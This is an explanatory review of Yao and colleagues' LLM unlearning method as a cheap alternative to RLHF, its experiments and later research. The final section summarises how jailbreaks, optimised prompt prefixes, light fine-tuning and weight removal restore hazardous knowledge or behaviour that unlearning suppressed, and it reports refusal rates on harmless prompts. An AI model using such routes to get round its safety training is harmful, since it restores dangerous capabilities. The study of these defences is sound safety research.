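# Yuanshun Yao's case for unlearning as a cheap alternative to RLHF, and how it held up

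## What did Yao propose, and why did he expect it to be cheaper than RLHF?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen behaviour or piece of knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Much of the early interest in it came from privacy, because a developer may have to remove a person's data from a trained model when that person withdraws consent. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) instead treated harmful answers as the thing to forget. They offered unlearning as a cheap alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of getting a language model to behave as people want. Later papers call their method LLMU.

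Yuanshun Yao did this work at ByteDance Research and had moved to Meta's generative AI group by the time the paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. His background was in security. The University of Chicago's *Computer Scientists Design Method to Close Backdoors in AI-Based Security* lists him among the student researchers on a project about hidden triggers that make a neural network misbehave. His co-authors were Xiaojun Xu, also of ByteDance Research, and Yang Liu, who had moved to the University of California, Santa Cruz by 2024.

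### RLHF and unlearning before 2023

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. This objective does not favour refusing a request for help with a poisoning. Fine-tuning is any later, shorter round of training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose.

RLHF fine-tunes a language model in three stages. The standard description comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, people write demonstrations of good answers, and the model trains on them. Next, people rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model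 scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher.

OpenAI hired 40 contractors for the labelling. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings 33,000, with another 31,000 unlabelled prompts for the reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. An alternative proposed in 2023 had to beat this three-stage recipe. The field has since expanded it into a broader set of "post-training" techniques, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes.

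Unlearning was developed on much simpler models. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) report in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* that work on deep networks had mostly tried to make image classifiers forget a whole class, such as cats or ships, until they did no better on it than chance. In that setting, researchers can define success exactly and compare the result with a model retrained without the data. They can do neither with a large language model, because its output is open-ended text, which leaves "forgotten" without a precise definition, and retraining it for comparison costs too much. Outsiders also often cannot see the training corpus.

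Yao and his co-authors describe their work as among the first on unlearning in language models, but Jang and colleagues had used gradient ascent, the core of LLMU, a year earlier. They made language models of up to 2.7 billion parameters forget specific 200-token passages, with little loss of general ability in the larger ones. That work is hard to reconcile with the remark Yao and colleagues added in their 2024 version, that no unlearning method for large language models had existed before theirs. However, Jang's group wanted to remove particular strings for privacy, whereas Yao's group wanted to remove a *kind* of answer, including answers to prompts not used in the training.

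### The argument for negative examples

Yao's case starts with the cost of data. A negative example is a prompt paired with an answer the model should not give. Developers collect these almost as a by-product, because users report bad answers and red teams (testers who attack a model on purpose) provoke them. An unaligned model also produces such answers readily, so software can do much of the collecting. A positive example pairs the prompt with an answer the model should give, which often means hiring someone to write it. This contrast is fair for RLHF's demonstrations but less so for its rankings, where contractors compare answers that a model has already written.

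Yao and colleagues also expect unlearning to be faster than RLHF. Their example is a prompt asking how to hurt people most efficiently, for which an unaligned model gives high probability to next tokens such as "Gun" or "Poison". On their account, RLHF needs many iterations over good and bad samples before the harmful tokens become less likely than the helpful ones. A developer who only wants to avoid the harmful tokens can lower their probability directly. Without examples of good answers, the developer doesn't know which direction leads to one, but moving away from a known bad answer is, in their words, "almost guaranteed" to work. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary fine-tuning, and the set of examples is small.

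Yao and coauthors accept a method that doesn't teach the model what a good answer is because, they argue, undesirable outputs often do far more damage than the benefits of desirable ones can offset. One harmful answer can lose a developer more trust than many good ones earn. They conclude that a developer with few resources should stop the harm first, even if the model then answers harmful prompts with nonsense or blank space. They openly count nonsense as success, since a model can't learn to give a proper refusal without seeing one. They did not test their premise about damage, which suits a public chatbot that strangers are trying to embarrass much better than a medical service, where a blank reply to a question about an overdose could itself do harm.

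Yao and colleagues also preferred that a model output nonsense rather than a plausible falsehood. Working at the same time, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had made a model forget Harry Potter by fine-tuning it to answer like a model that had never been trained on the books. Yao and colleagues objected that a model fine-tuned this way may describe Harry Potter as an actor or a writer, and that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

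The remaining advantage they claim applies when a developer already knows which training samples cause the misbehaviour. Removing the influence of those samples directly should then work better than trying to outweigh it with good examples. This is most convincing for copyright, where the offending text is a particular book. It gives little support to the comparison with RLHF, which concerns harmfulness in general, because they say explicitly that the examples used there need not come from the model's training data.

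### The update rule

The method needs a forget set of negative examples and a retain set of ordinary text or questions, which the paper calls normal data. Yao and colleagues set four goals: the model should stop giving the unwanted answers, the effect should carry over to similar prompts it has not seen, its answers to ordinary prompts should stay close to the original model's, and the whole procedure should be cheap. At each training step the model's parameters θ change as follows:

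$$\theta_{t+1} \leftarrow \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\text{nor}}$$

The three ε values are weights that the developer sets, and each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises a loss fastest. Subtracting a gradient lowers the loss, as in normal training. Two of the losses build on the ordinary training loss for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, which is high when the model finds the answer improbable:

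$$L(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

**Forgetting.** $L_{\text{fgt}}$ is this loss summed over the forget set with its sign reversed. Each step that lowers $L_{\text{fgt}}$ therefore raises the loss on the harmful answers, making them less likely. This is called gradient ascent. Yao and his coauthors found it much more effective to compute the loss only on the answer's tokens, not the prompt's.

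The **random mismatch** term, $L_{\text{rdn}}$, is the ordinary loss on harmful prompts paired with irrelevant answers taken from the retain set. Minimising it teaches the model to answer a harmful question with an unrelated but grammatical reply. The term is meant to discourage the model from losing its ability to write at all, which would also stop it producing harmful answers.

**Keeping the rest.** $L_{\text{nor}}$ measures how far the model has drifted on ordinary prompts:

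$$L_{\text{nor}} = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^o}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

The sum runs over the retain set, $\theta^o$ is the original model, and KL divergence measures the gap between two probability distributions, with a result that depends on their order. With the original model first, the penalty is heaviest where the original gave a token non-negligible probability and the new model gives it almost none, so the new model has to keep assigning probability to everything the original could generate. RLHF typically uses the reverse order.

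The authors offer a further reason for the mismatch term. Write *g* for the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer and *r* for the gradient on a random one. A small step of gradient ascent with learning rate λ raises the harmful answer's loss by roughly λ‖g‖², which almost vanishes when *g* is small. Adding the mismatch term changes the gain to

$$\lambda \lVert g \rVert^2 - \lambda\, g \cdot r$$

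The extra piece helps if *r* points away from *g* and hurts if *r* points the same way. When it helps, it shrinks only in proportion to *g*, while the original gain shrinks with the square of *g*. The authors say only that they hope some of the random answers will point away from *g*, so the derivation shows that the term can help but not how often it does.

Yao and coauthors tested two variants. "GA" sets $\epsilon_2$ to zero, which drops the mismatch loss but keeps the KL term, and "GA+Mismatch" uses all three losses. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, GA+Mismatch ran for 1,000 batches of two examples each, with loss weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.

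"Only negative examples" therefore means only that nobody has to supply a good answer to a harmful prompt. Yao and his coauthors also rule out using another model to write one. But the method does need ordinary questions with ordinary answers, from people or from an AI, both to keep the model's other behavior from changing and to supply data for the mismatch term. Such data is easy to find. For the harmfulness experiments, they took their negative examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels, and their ordinary ones from TruthfulQA, a public set of factual questions.

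### What the authors saw while building it

Yao and his co-authors argued that gradient ascent, which researchers often regard as crude, would do less damage in a large language model because such a model has spare capacity. But in their own trials on OPT-1.3B, after about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent alone, the model wrote nonsense in reply to both harmful and ordinary prompts. When asked which language all Europeans speak, it kept repeating the string "### Answer:". They concluded that preserving ordinary performance is generally harder than forgetting. Further training on ordinary answers with the usual loss did not preserve it well. Tying the model to its original output distribution worked best, which is why they added the KL term.

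The training loss was also a poor guide to progress. In a classifier, a high loss on the forget set is a strong sign that forgetting has worked. But in this case the loss on harmful examples had passed 60 after roughly 200 batches, and the model kept giving harmful answers until near 1,000 batches, when its replies had become pure whitespace. Yao and coauthors recommend continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss has risen sharply.

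They do not explain the gap, but the arithmetic of gradient ascent suggests a reason. The loss measures how likely the model is to produce one particular wording. When a step lowers the score of one token at the model's output, it raises the scores of all the others, especially those that were already likely. Lowering "Gun" may therefore raise "Poison", until training reaches an example in the forget set that lowers "Poison" too. A model can thus assign a very low probability to every answer in the forget set and still write harmful answers that are not in it.

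The third observation is that the forget set and the retain set should share a format. If the forget set consists of questions and answers while the retain set is prose from novels, for example, the model can learn to reply with nonsense to anything that looks like a question. It would then score perfectly on harmful questions without having unlearned anything about harm. Yao's team therefore matched the formats by pairing TruthfulQA with PKU-SafeRLHF. This removes the most obvious cue, but a model can still find a subtler one, and later researchers found that unlearning often acts as a filter on prompts and leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

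### Copyright and hallucination

Yao and colleagues applied the same rule to two other tasks, using OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For copyright, they first fine-tuned each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, then unlearned part of it and prompted the model with 200-character extracts. On Llama 2, the share of prompts that leaked text from the book fell from 81% to 0% or 1%, depending on the variant, and the output was mostly a single repeated character. For hallucination, they unlearned false answers to deliberately misleading questions, and Llama 2's rate of hallucinated answers to similar, unseen questions fell from 45.5% to 8.5%. The model did not become better informed, since, as Yao and colleagues note, it only had to learn which questions to answer and which to leave alone. The test also counted an answer as hallucinated only if it resembled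 the false answer clearly more than the true one, so gibberish did not count as hallucination.

### When the 2% claim appeared

The paper's best-known claim is that unlearning achieves better alignment than RLHF with 2% of its computing time. Yao and colleagues also presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop, which met on 16 December 2023, according to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023). The workshop abstract lists the same three advantages but includes neither the 2% figure nor the claim to outperform RLHF. It describes the computation required only as "comparable to fine-tuning", and it calls the work "the first" on unlearning in large language models.

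The preprint that Yao and colleagues posted in October already included the 2% figure in its abstract, along with the more modest phrase "among the first". Organisers collect abstracts well before a meeting, so the workshop text may well be older than the preprint.

The 2024 conference abstract keeps the 2% figure but drops a sentence from the preprint's abstract that described unlearning as particularly appealing for practitioners with limited resources whose priority is to stop bad outputs. That condition remains in the introduction, but the abstract now makes the comparison with RLHF without it. In their slides for the same conference, Yao and colleagues are more careful than in either abstract. They claim "comparable performance to RLHF" and conclude that unlearning "could be an alternative in alignment". All of these versions rest on a single comparison, on the smallest of the three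 models.

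## Did the experiments show that negative examples and 2% of the computing time are enough?

The 2% figure comes from a comparison on OPT-1.3B. Yao and colleagues ran the full RLHF pipeline on PKU-SafeRLHF, ran their own method on the harmful answers from the same dataset, and timed both on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. They then gave each model 200 harmful prompts from the forget set, 200 harmful prompts it had not seen, and 200 ordinary questions. A classifier checked the answers to harmful prompts, and the harmful rate is the share it flagged. A blank reply counts as harmless, so they also measured diversity, the share of unique tokens in the output. A separate reward model scored the answers to ordinary questions, where a higher score is better.

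| Training | Harmful rate, unlearned prompts | Harmful rate, unseen prompts | Diversity, unlearned / unseen | Reward, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47% | 53% | 0.787 / 0.804 | −3.599 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34% | 38% | 0.801 / 0.807 | −2.916 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.868 / 0.876 | −3.212 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.118 / 0.101 | −3.838 |
| Ascent with random mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.832 / 0.818 | −2.982 |
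| Ascent with a fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.864 / 0.816 | −3.257 |

### What the harmful rates show

With 200 prompts in a group, half a percentage point is one prompt, so on unseen prompts ascent with random mismatch produced 14 harmful answers and RLHF produced 15. The 95% confidence interval around 14 out of 200 runs from about 4% to 11%, so this is a tie. On the prompts used for unlearning, RLHF did better, with 8 harmful answers against 12. Yao and colleagues' conference slides use the word "comparable", which describes the results more accurately than the paper's "better".

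Plain gradient ascent gave 6 harmful answers to unseen prompts, against 15 for RLHF. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, with a p-value of about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Plain ascent's output also had a diversity of 0.1, which means it was mostly blank space or one repeated character. By Yao's own standard, which counts nonsense as success, plain ascent did at least as well as RLHF in a small fraction of the time, but few people would call that better alignment.

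The mismatch variant scored 0.83 for diversity, but very short replies also score high on this measure. In the paper's sample outputs, a nonsense detector replaced unreadable text with "I can't assist it." That sentence appears in six of the seven replies shown for this variant on unlearned prompts. The seventh reply answers a question about whom to steal money from with a remark about the mass of the solar system.

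The harmful rate on unseen prompts was 38% after supervised fine-tuning alone, compared with 34.5% for a baseline that Yao's team fine-tuned on a collection of books. This fits Yao's argument that good examples suppress bad answers only indirectly. The supervised stage may also have worked poorly here, which would mean that the RLHF run built on it started from a weak model.

### The fixed refusal

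The best result for Yao's case is in the last row of the table. Yao and colleagues replaced the random answers in the mismatch term with the sentence "I can't assist it.", which takes almost no effort to write, and re-tuned the loss weights. The harmful rates matched those of plain ascent, and the replies were readable. This largely answers the complaint that unlearning leaves users with gibberish.

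The refusal is also a desired answer, though, which the original argument said a developer could do without. The mismatch term is now ordinary supervised training on refusals, with the same positive example for every harmful prompt. The authors do not report a run that trains on the refusal without gradient ascent, so the result doesn't show how much the negative examples contributed. A model that had learned to refuse anything resembling a PKU-SafeRLHF question would get the same score.

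### Weaknesses in the design

Yao and his co-authors say the comparison put their method at a disadvantage because RLHF also used good answers, which are expensive to collect. They are right about the data, but the main measure, the rate of harmful answers, favours unlearning. RLHF is meant to make answers helpful as well as harmless, and that rate doesn't measure helpfulness.

Yao and his coauthors left the RLHF settings "mostly default" but chose the unlearning settings separately for each model. For plain gradient ascent on harmful answers, the weight on the forgetting loss was 0.5 for OPT-1.3B, 0.1 for OPT-2.7B and 0.05 for Llama 2. The 2% figure leaves out the computing time spent finding those values. Fifty trial runs at 2% each would take as much computing time as one RLHF run, although a careful RLHF run needs tuning too.

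The classifier that judged harm was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yao and his coauthors see this as a reason to trust it, and it probably is accurate on typical answers from that dataset. But the "unseen" prompts also come from there, so the experiment tests whether unlearning carries over to similar questions and provides little evidence about other kinds of harmful request.

The ordinary questions have a similar problem, because they come from TruthfulQA, which also supplied the retain set. They therefore test the model where training had protected it most directly. The scores are also noisy. Ascent with mismatch scored 0.6 points above the original model, which Yao and his coauthors attribute to sampling randomness. If chance can produce a gap that large, the 0.23 points between that variant and RLHF don't show that either is better.

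The paper acknowledges one limitation, that the method might cause refusals on normal prompts, but doesn't report how often this happens. Its samples include one such failure, in which the mismatch variant answered "In real life, who lives at 4 Privet Drive?" with nonsense that the detector had to replace.

The authors say on the required NeurIPS checklist that they report no statistical tests because these "would be too costly" for language models. Their run-time chart stops at eight hours, so 2% of the RLHF time is less than ten minutes. Five more unlearning runs would have taken less than an hour and shown how much the results vary.

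All these results come from one model with 1.3 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023. The speed advantage over this particular RLHF run is so large that most of these objections don't overturn it, but they do undermine the claim of better alignment.

### Is RLHF still the right yardstick for cost?

When Yao wrote, there was already a way to train on preferences that took less computation than RLHF. Earlier in 2023, Rafailov and colleagues had proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) describe RLHF as unstable and resource-intensive because it keeps three language models loaded at once, and they work with the DPO family for its stability and efficiency.

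A rough count suggests that none of the fiftyfold gap would remain per training step if unlearning were compared with DPO on answers of similar length. A backward pass through a network takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. One DPO step trains on two answers and runs the original model forward on both, which is equivalent to eight forward passes. One step of Yao's method with mismatch trains on a harmful, a random and an ordinary answer and runs the original model forward on the last, which is equivalent to ten. Unlearning could still take less computing time overall if it needs fewer steps, but the 2% figure is no evidence of that.

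The remaining argument for unlearning is the cost of data, and AI feedback, in which a language model writes or ranks answers in place of human labellers, has weakened that argument. Anthropic researchers had described a version of AI feedback in 2022, in a paper that Yao and his co-authors cite. For one of their baselines, Duan's team used GPT-3.5 to annotate a synthetic preference dataset of about 14,000 pairs, as large as their human one. Yao had assumed that no other model would be available to help, but a developer who can query an aligned model has little reason to accept that restriction.

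Duan and colleagues also offer a better argument for Yao's approach than its cost. They found that the preferred answers in human preference data are often barely less harmful than the rejected ones, and that a worrying number are themselves toxic. Training towards such answers reinforces some of the harm. People recognise bad answers more reliably than they produce or agree on good ones, so negative labels may be more accurate as well as cheaper.

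### Why gradient ascent collapses

Gradient ascent on negative examples minimises the log-probability of an unwanted answer. That log-probability has no lower bound, a problem that better data cannot fix. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) attribute the collapse of unlearned models to this problem.

In a simple classifier, the size of the gradient on a label's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the label's probability. The gradient therefore shrinks as ordinary training raises *p* towards 1, but approaches its maximum as gradient ascent lowers *p* towards 0. As a result, gradient ascent keeps changing the parameters just as strongly long after the model has stopped giving an answer. In Yao's own trial, the loss reached 60, which corresponds to a probability of around 10⁻²⁶, and training continued for another 800 batches.

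Zhang's group derived their repair, negative preference optimization (NPO), from DPO. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, σ is the function $1/(1+e^{-t})$, and β is a positive constant. Unlearning has no preferred answer, so Zhang's group dropped that term and doubled the loss. Write *r* for the ratio of the new probability of the unwanted answer to its original probability. Then

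$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss cannot go below zero. Since the gradient of $r^\beta$ is $\beta r^\beta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, differentiating gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Gradient ascent has the same expression with a weight of 1 in place of the fraction. At the start, *r* is 1, so the fraction is also 1 and the two methods take the same step. Suppose each token of a 50-token answer has since become less likely by a factor of *e*, so that *r* = *e*⁻⁵⁰. With β = 0.1, $r^\beta$ is *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, and the fraction is about 0.013. NPO then gives that answer about 75 times less weight than gradient ascent does. As β approaches zero, the fraction approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

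The weight never reaches zero, so NPO slows the drift without stopping it. Zhang's group proved that, for a simple logistic model and nearly unrelated examples, the distance from the original parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

They tested this with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The model first learns all the authors and then has to forget some of them. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a comparison model without the forgotten ones and test statistically whether the two models behave alike. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to matching the comparison model at its sixth step, then deteriorated sharply. At 5%, only NPO variants passed the test. At 10%, only NPO combined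 with ordinary training on the retain set passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. With a heavier weight on the retain set, the same combination passed even at 50% and 90%.

The NPO model also wrote fluent text where the gradient ascent model produced "narr narr narr". One author it was trained to forget had an occupational therapist and a meteorologist as parents. When asked about them, the NPO model described a blacksmith and a midwife. Zhang's group wanted this kind of answer because a model never trained on text about the author would also guess, but Yao would have preferred nonsense. TOFU tests whether models forget facts, so these results do not show that NPO makes a chatbot safe.

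### Later work on learning from bad answers

Duan and colleagues applied the idea to reducing harmful answers, using the same PKU-SafeRLHF data and including Yao's gradient ascent among their baselines. They reject plain suppression of bad answers because it ruins the model. Their method needs only negative examples from people. During training, the model writes several answers of its own to each prompt, sometimes under instructions to behave morally, and the loss makes the human-labelled bad answer less likely relative to the average of these. Averaging limits the effect of any single poor sample. They report less harmful and more informative answers than strong baselines, with comparable text quality and faster convergence.

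That supports half of Yao's position. The method still needed good answers, but the model generated them, so people didn't have to. It could do this because Duan's team started from Alpaca, which already followed instructions. The unaligned OPT models in Yao's experiments were much less able to generate good answers.

The most striking evidence for negative examples comes from mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt 7,500 problems, checked the final answers automatically, and updated the model only on its wrong attempts. With one try per problem, its accuracy on the MATH test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in Yao's RLHF run, reached 76.6% using both right and wrong attempts. Training on right attempts alone reached 74.1% and made the model's answers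 less varied. With 256 tries per problem, the model trained this way solved 91.2% of the problems, while the original model and the one trained on mistakes each solved 96.9%.

This training did not collapse, for two reasons. Zhu and colleagues minimise the probability of each wrong token instead of its logarithm, which weights the gradient by that probability, so the gradient shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. They also sample the wrong attempts from the current model, so a mistake drops out of training once the model stops making it. Yao's forget set is fixed, so training keeps penalising answers the model no longer gives.

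When training lowers the probability of a wrong token, most of that probability goes to the most likely alternatives, as with "Gun" and "Poison". In a model with strong mathematical training, the next most likely step is often right. Zhu's group therefore describe the training as refining a model's existing knowledge, and they recommend their method for models with a strong prior. Their method still trains on correct attempts, at a tenth of their usual weight, and it matched PPO's 76.6%. The training also takes considerable computing time, since the model writes eight attempts at every problem in a batch of 1,024.

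The choice of bad answers also seems to matter. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that during a critical phase of training on multiple-choice questions, each negative example improved accuracy far more than each positive one. Near-misses, which are plausible but wrong answers, had the greatest effect, and training on correct answers alone barely lowered their likelihood. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with convincing reasoning. If the same holds for harmful answers, the crude ones that Yao could collect automatically may be the least useful, though these studies measured accuracy, not safety.

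Some recent papers use "negative" to mean nearly the opposite of what it means in Yao's method. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to *imitate* 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers. The model improved substantially, because long solutions contain useful steps even when the final answer is wrong, but it trailed a model trained on correct solutions by 5–10%.

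*LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as unlearning from negative examples alone, and its examples are false replacements such as "The capital of France is Lyon." Although the paper describes the loss as suppressing undesired responses, the formula raises the probability of these replacements. The method is therefore ordinary fine-tuning towards a chosen answer, much like the Harry Potter work that Yao criticised. It updates only small matrices added to the frozen model, which the authors estimate reduces computation about tenfold.

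On a benchmark of real-world facts, LUNE kept the model from giving the target answer on 88.5% of prompts, compared with 85.0% for a baseline named after Yao. The paper describes one version of that baseline as using "the same negative-only objective" as LUNE, so the comparison may not test Yao's gradient ascent at all. Liu and colleagues concede that their method is not unlearning in the strict sense, because the original knowledge may remain in the frozen weights and a rephrased or adversarial question might bring it out.

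## Does unlearned behaviour stay gone under fine-tuning and jailbreaks?

The comparison behind the 2% figure tested each model right after training. Once a model is in use, people may fine-tune it further or attack it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its training was meant to prevent. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested Yao's method against both.

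### A direct test of LLMU

Doshi and Stickland used LLMU to make two open chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, forget biology as Wikipedia covers it. Zephyr's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions fell from 0.646 to 0.074. Simple prompt changes, such as rephrasing or translating the question, raised it to as much as 0.259, and fine-tuning on ordinary web text, not chosen for its biology, raised it to 0.647. Llama's accuracy fell from 0.696 to 0.117, then rose to as much as 0.396 with prompt changes and 0.713 with fine-tuning. In most cases, 100 training steps were enough for a full recovery.

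Random guessing among four options would score about 0.25, so 0.074 is too low for a model that has merely lost the knowledge. Zephyr was right on 47% of the questions it answered, which implies that it answered only about 16% of them. Under the most effective change of prompt, it answered about 48% of the questions and got slightly more than half of those right. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the model still had the information but had learned a filter that stopped it from answering.

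Unlearning did heavy damage to the models' general abilities. Doshi and Stickland also had the models forget material from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. After Llama unlearned the biology material, its score fell from 65.1% to 51.2% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 8.07 to 5.17 on MT-Bench, which rates conversation. Part of the drop reflects their selection rule, which accepted the first checkpoint that scored below 20% on the forgotten subject, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench.

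After unlearning the Wikipedia biology text, Zephyr could still pass an exam, but it had become far worse than random at predicting web text. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.90 to about 2 billion. A model that guessed at random from Zephyr's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens would score about 32,000.

Each LLMU run took about an hour on one A100 GPU, and Doshi and Stickland needed roughly ten runs for every combination of model and dataset. Their models are five or six times the size of the one Yao timed, so the hours aren't directly comparable with his, but the tuning he left out of the 2% figure clearly takes enough time to matter.

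Doshi and Stickland left out Yao's random mismatch loss, which suits questions and answers better than the prose they used. In Yao's results that loss kept the output varied, so leaving it out may explain some of the side damage, but it probably doesn't explain the recovery. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text while holding them steady on ordinary text. Fine-tuning on web text also restored most of what RMU had suppressed, with Zephyr reaching 0.599 and Llama 0.695.

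Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had already used LLMU as a baseline on Zephyr-7B, with worse results. Accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 59.5% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 38.2% on cybersecurity. MMLU dropped from 58.5% to 45.2%, and MT-Bench from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible mark. Their own method, CUT (RMU in its later, revised form), lowered biology accuracy to 29.3% and left MMLU at 57.0%.

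The scoring rule explains part of the difference between the two studies. Li's group took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most likely as its answer, so a model that writes gibberish can still score well if it ranks the right letter first. The LLMU model seems to have done this, so it might have passed as harmless in Yao's test even though its WMDP score had fallen very little.

### Preference training is fragile too

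These results would favour RLHF only if it resisted fine-tuning and jailbreaks better. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning with safety training on the same model, Zephyr-7B. They used a public copy treated with RMU and made two more versions. They trained one with NPO, the bounded replacement for gradient ascent, and an added loss on the retain set. They trained the other with DPO to prefer refusals over correct answers to hazardous questions. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions and 58.1% on MMLU.

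| Zephyr-7B | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, after protection | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| With an optimised text placed before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| After removing a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| MMLU, after protection | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

The retain set does not overlap with the hazardous material, and ten examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions, so the knowledge must have survived all three treatments. With 1,000 retain-set examples, every version recovered completely.

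Preference training therefore failed in much the same way as unlearning. Fine-tuning on ten examples restored about nine-tenths of the accuracy that RMU had removed, four-fifths of what DPO had removed and two-thirds of what NPO had removed. Every recovery test that Łucki and colleagues tabulate recovered less from NPO, the closest of the three to Yao's method, than from DPO, and the NPO model also started with a higher MMLU score. So fragility alone is no reason to prefer RLHF, but the result doesn't rank unlearning above it, because DPO is only a relative of full RLHF and they trained this version narrowly on the topics in WMDP.

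### Removing knowledge or stopping behaviour

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Let θ be the model's weights, *U* the unlearning procedure and *Y* the correct answer to some question. The information is gone if and only if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost the fact would have no predictably different weights.

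Yao's harmful rate is a much weaker test than multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, which measure knowledge. For harmfulness, he mainly claimed to have stopped a behaviour, and a model can stop giving harmful answers while its weights still contain every dangerous fact. Neither Doshi and Stickland nor Łucki's group fine-tuned a model that had unlearned harmful answers and then counted how many came back, so their results are only indirect evidence about Yao's main claim. But if unlearning works as a filter in both cases, the behaviour probably returns as easily as the knowledge.

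How much this matters depends on who can train the model. If a company keeps the weights private and sells no fine-tuning, it has to worry mainly about prompts. Once it publishes the weights, it has to assume that strangers will fine-tune them. Doshi and Stickland's results with web text suggest that a customer could undo the unlearning by accident.

The evidence on jailbreak prompts is more favourable to Yao. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a Tsinghua University study, trained models on 100 harmful questions, with no jailbreaks, and tested them on 100 different ones. Its lead author is not the Zhang who proposed NPO. One of the study's methods, Safe Unlearning, combines NPO on harmful answers with ordinary training on refusals and on harmless conversations. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the unseen questions and how often models refused harmless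 prompts that sound dangerous. PAIR is an automated attack in which another model keeps revising the prompt.

| Training (Mistral-7B / Llama-3.1-8B) | Hand-written jailbreaks | PAIR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.2% / 67.8% | 73% / 80% | 2.8% / 4.0% |
| Refusals only | 27.3% / 54.3% | 65% / 69% | 5.6% / 4.4% |
| DPO, best setting | 0.4% / 0.2% | 25% / 14% | 24.4% / 35.6% |
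| RMU | 14.6% / 0.5% | 52% / 9% | 2.0% / 11.6% |
| Safe Unlearning | 1.7% / 0.8% | 26% / 15% | 7.2% / 29.6% |

The second row shows that training on refusals alone did badly on larger models, which is the control missing from Yao's fixed-refusal experiment. Most of the improvement came from adding the negative examples. This strongly supports his view that pushing a model away from bad answers does something that good answers can't.

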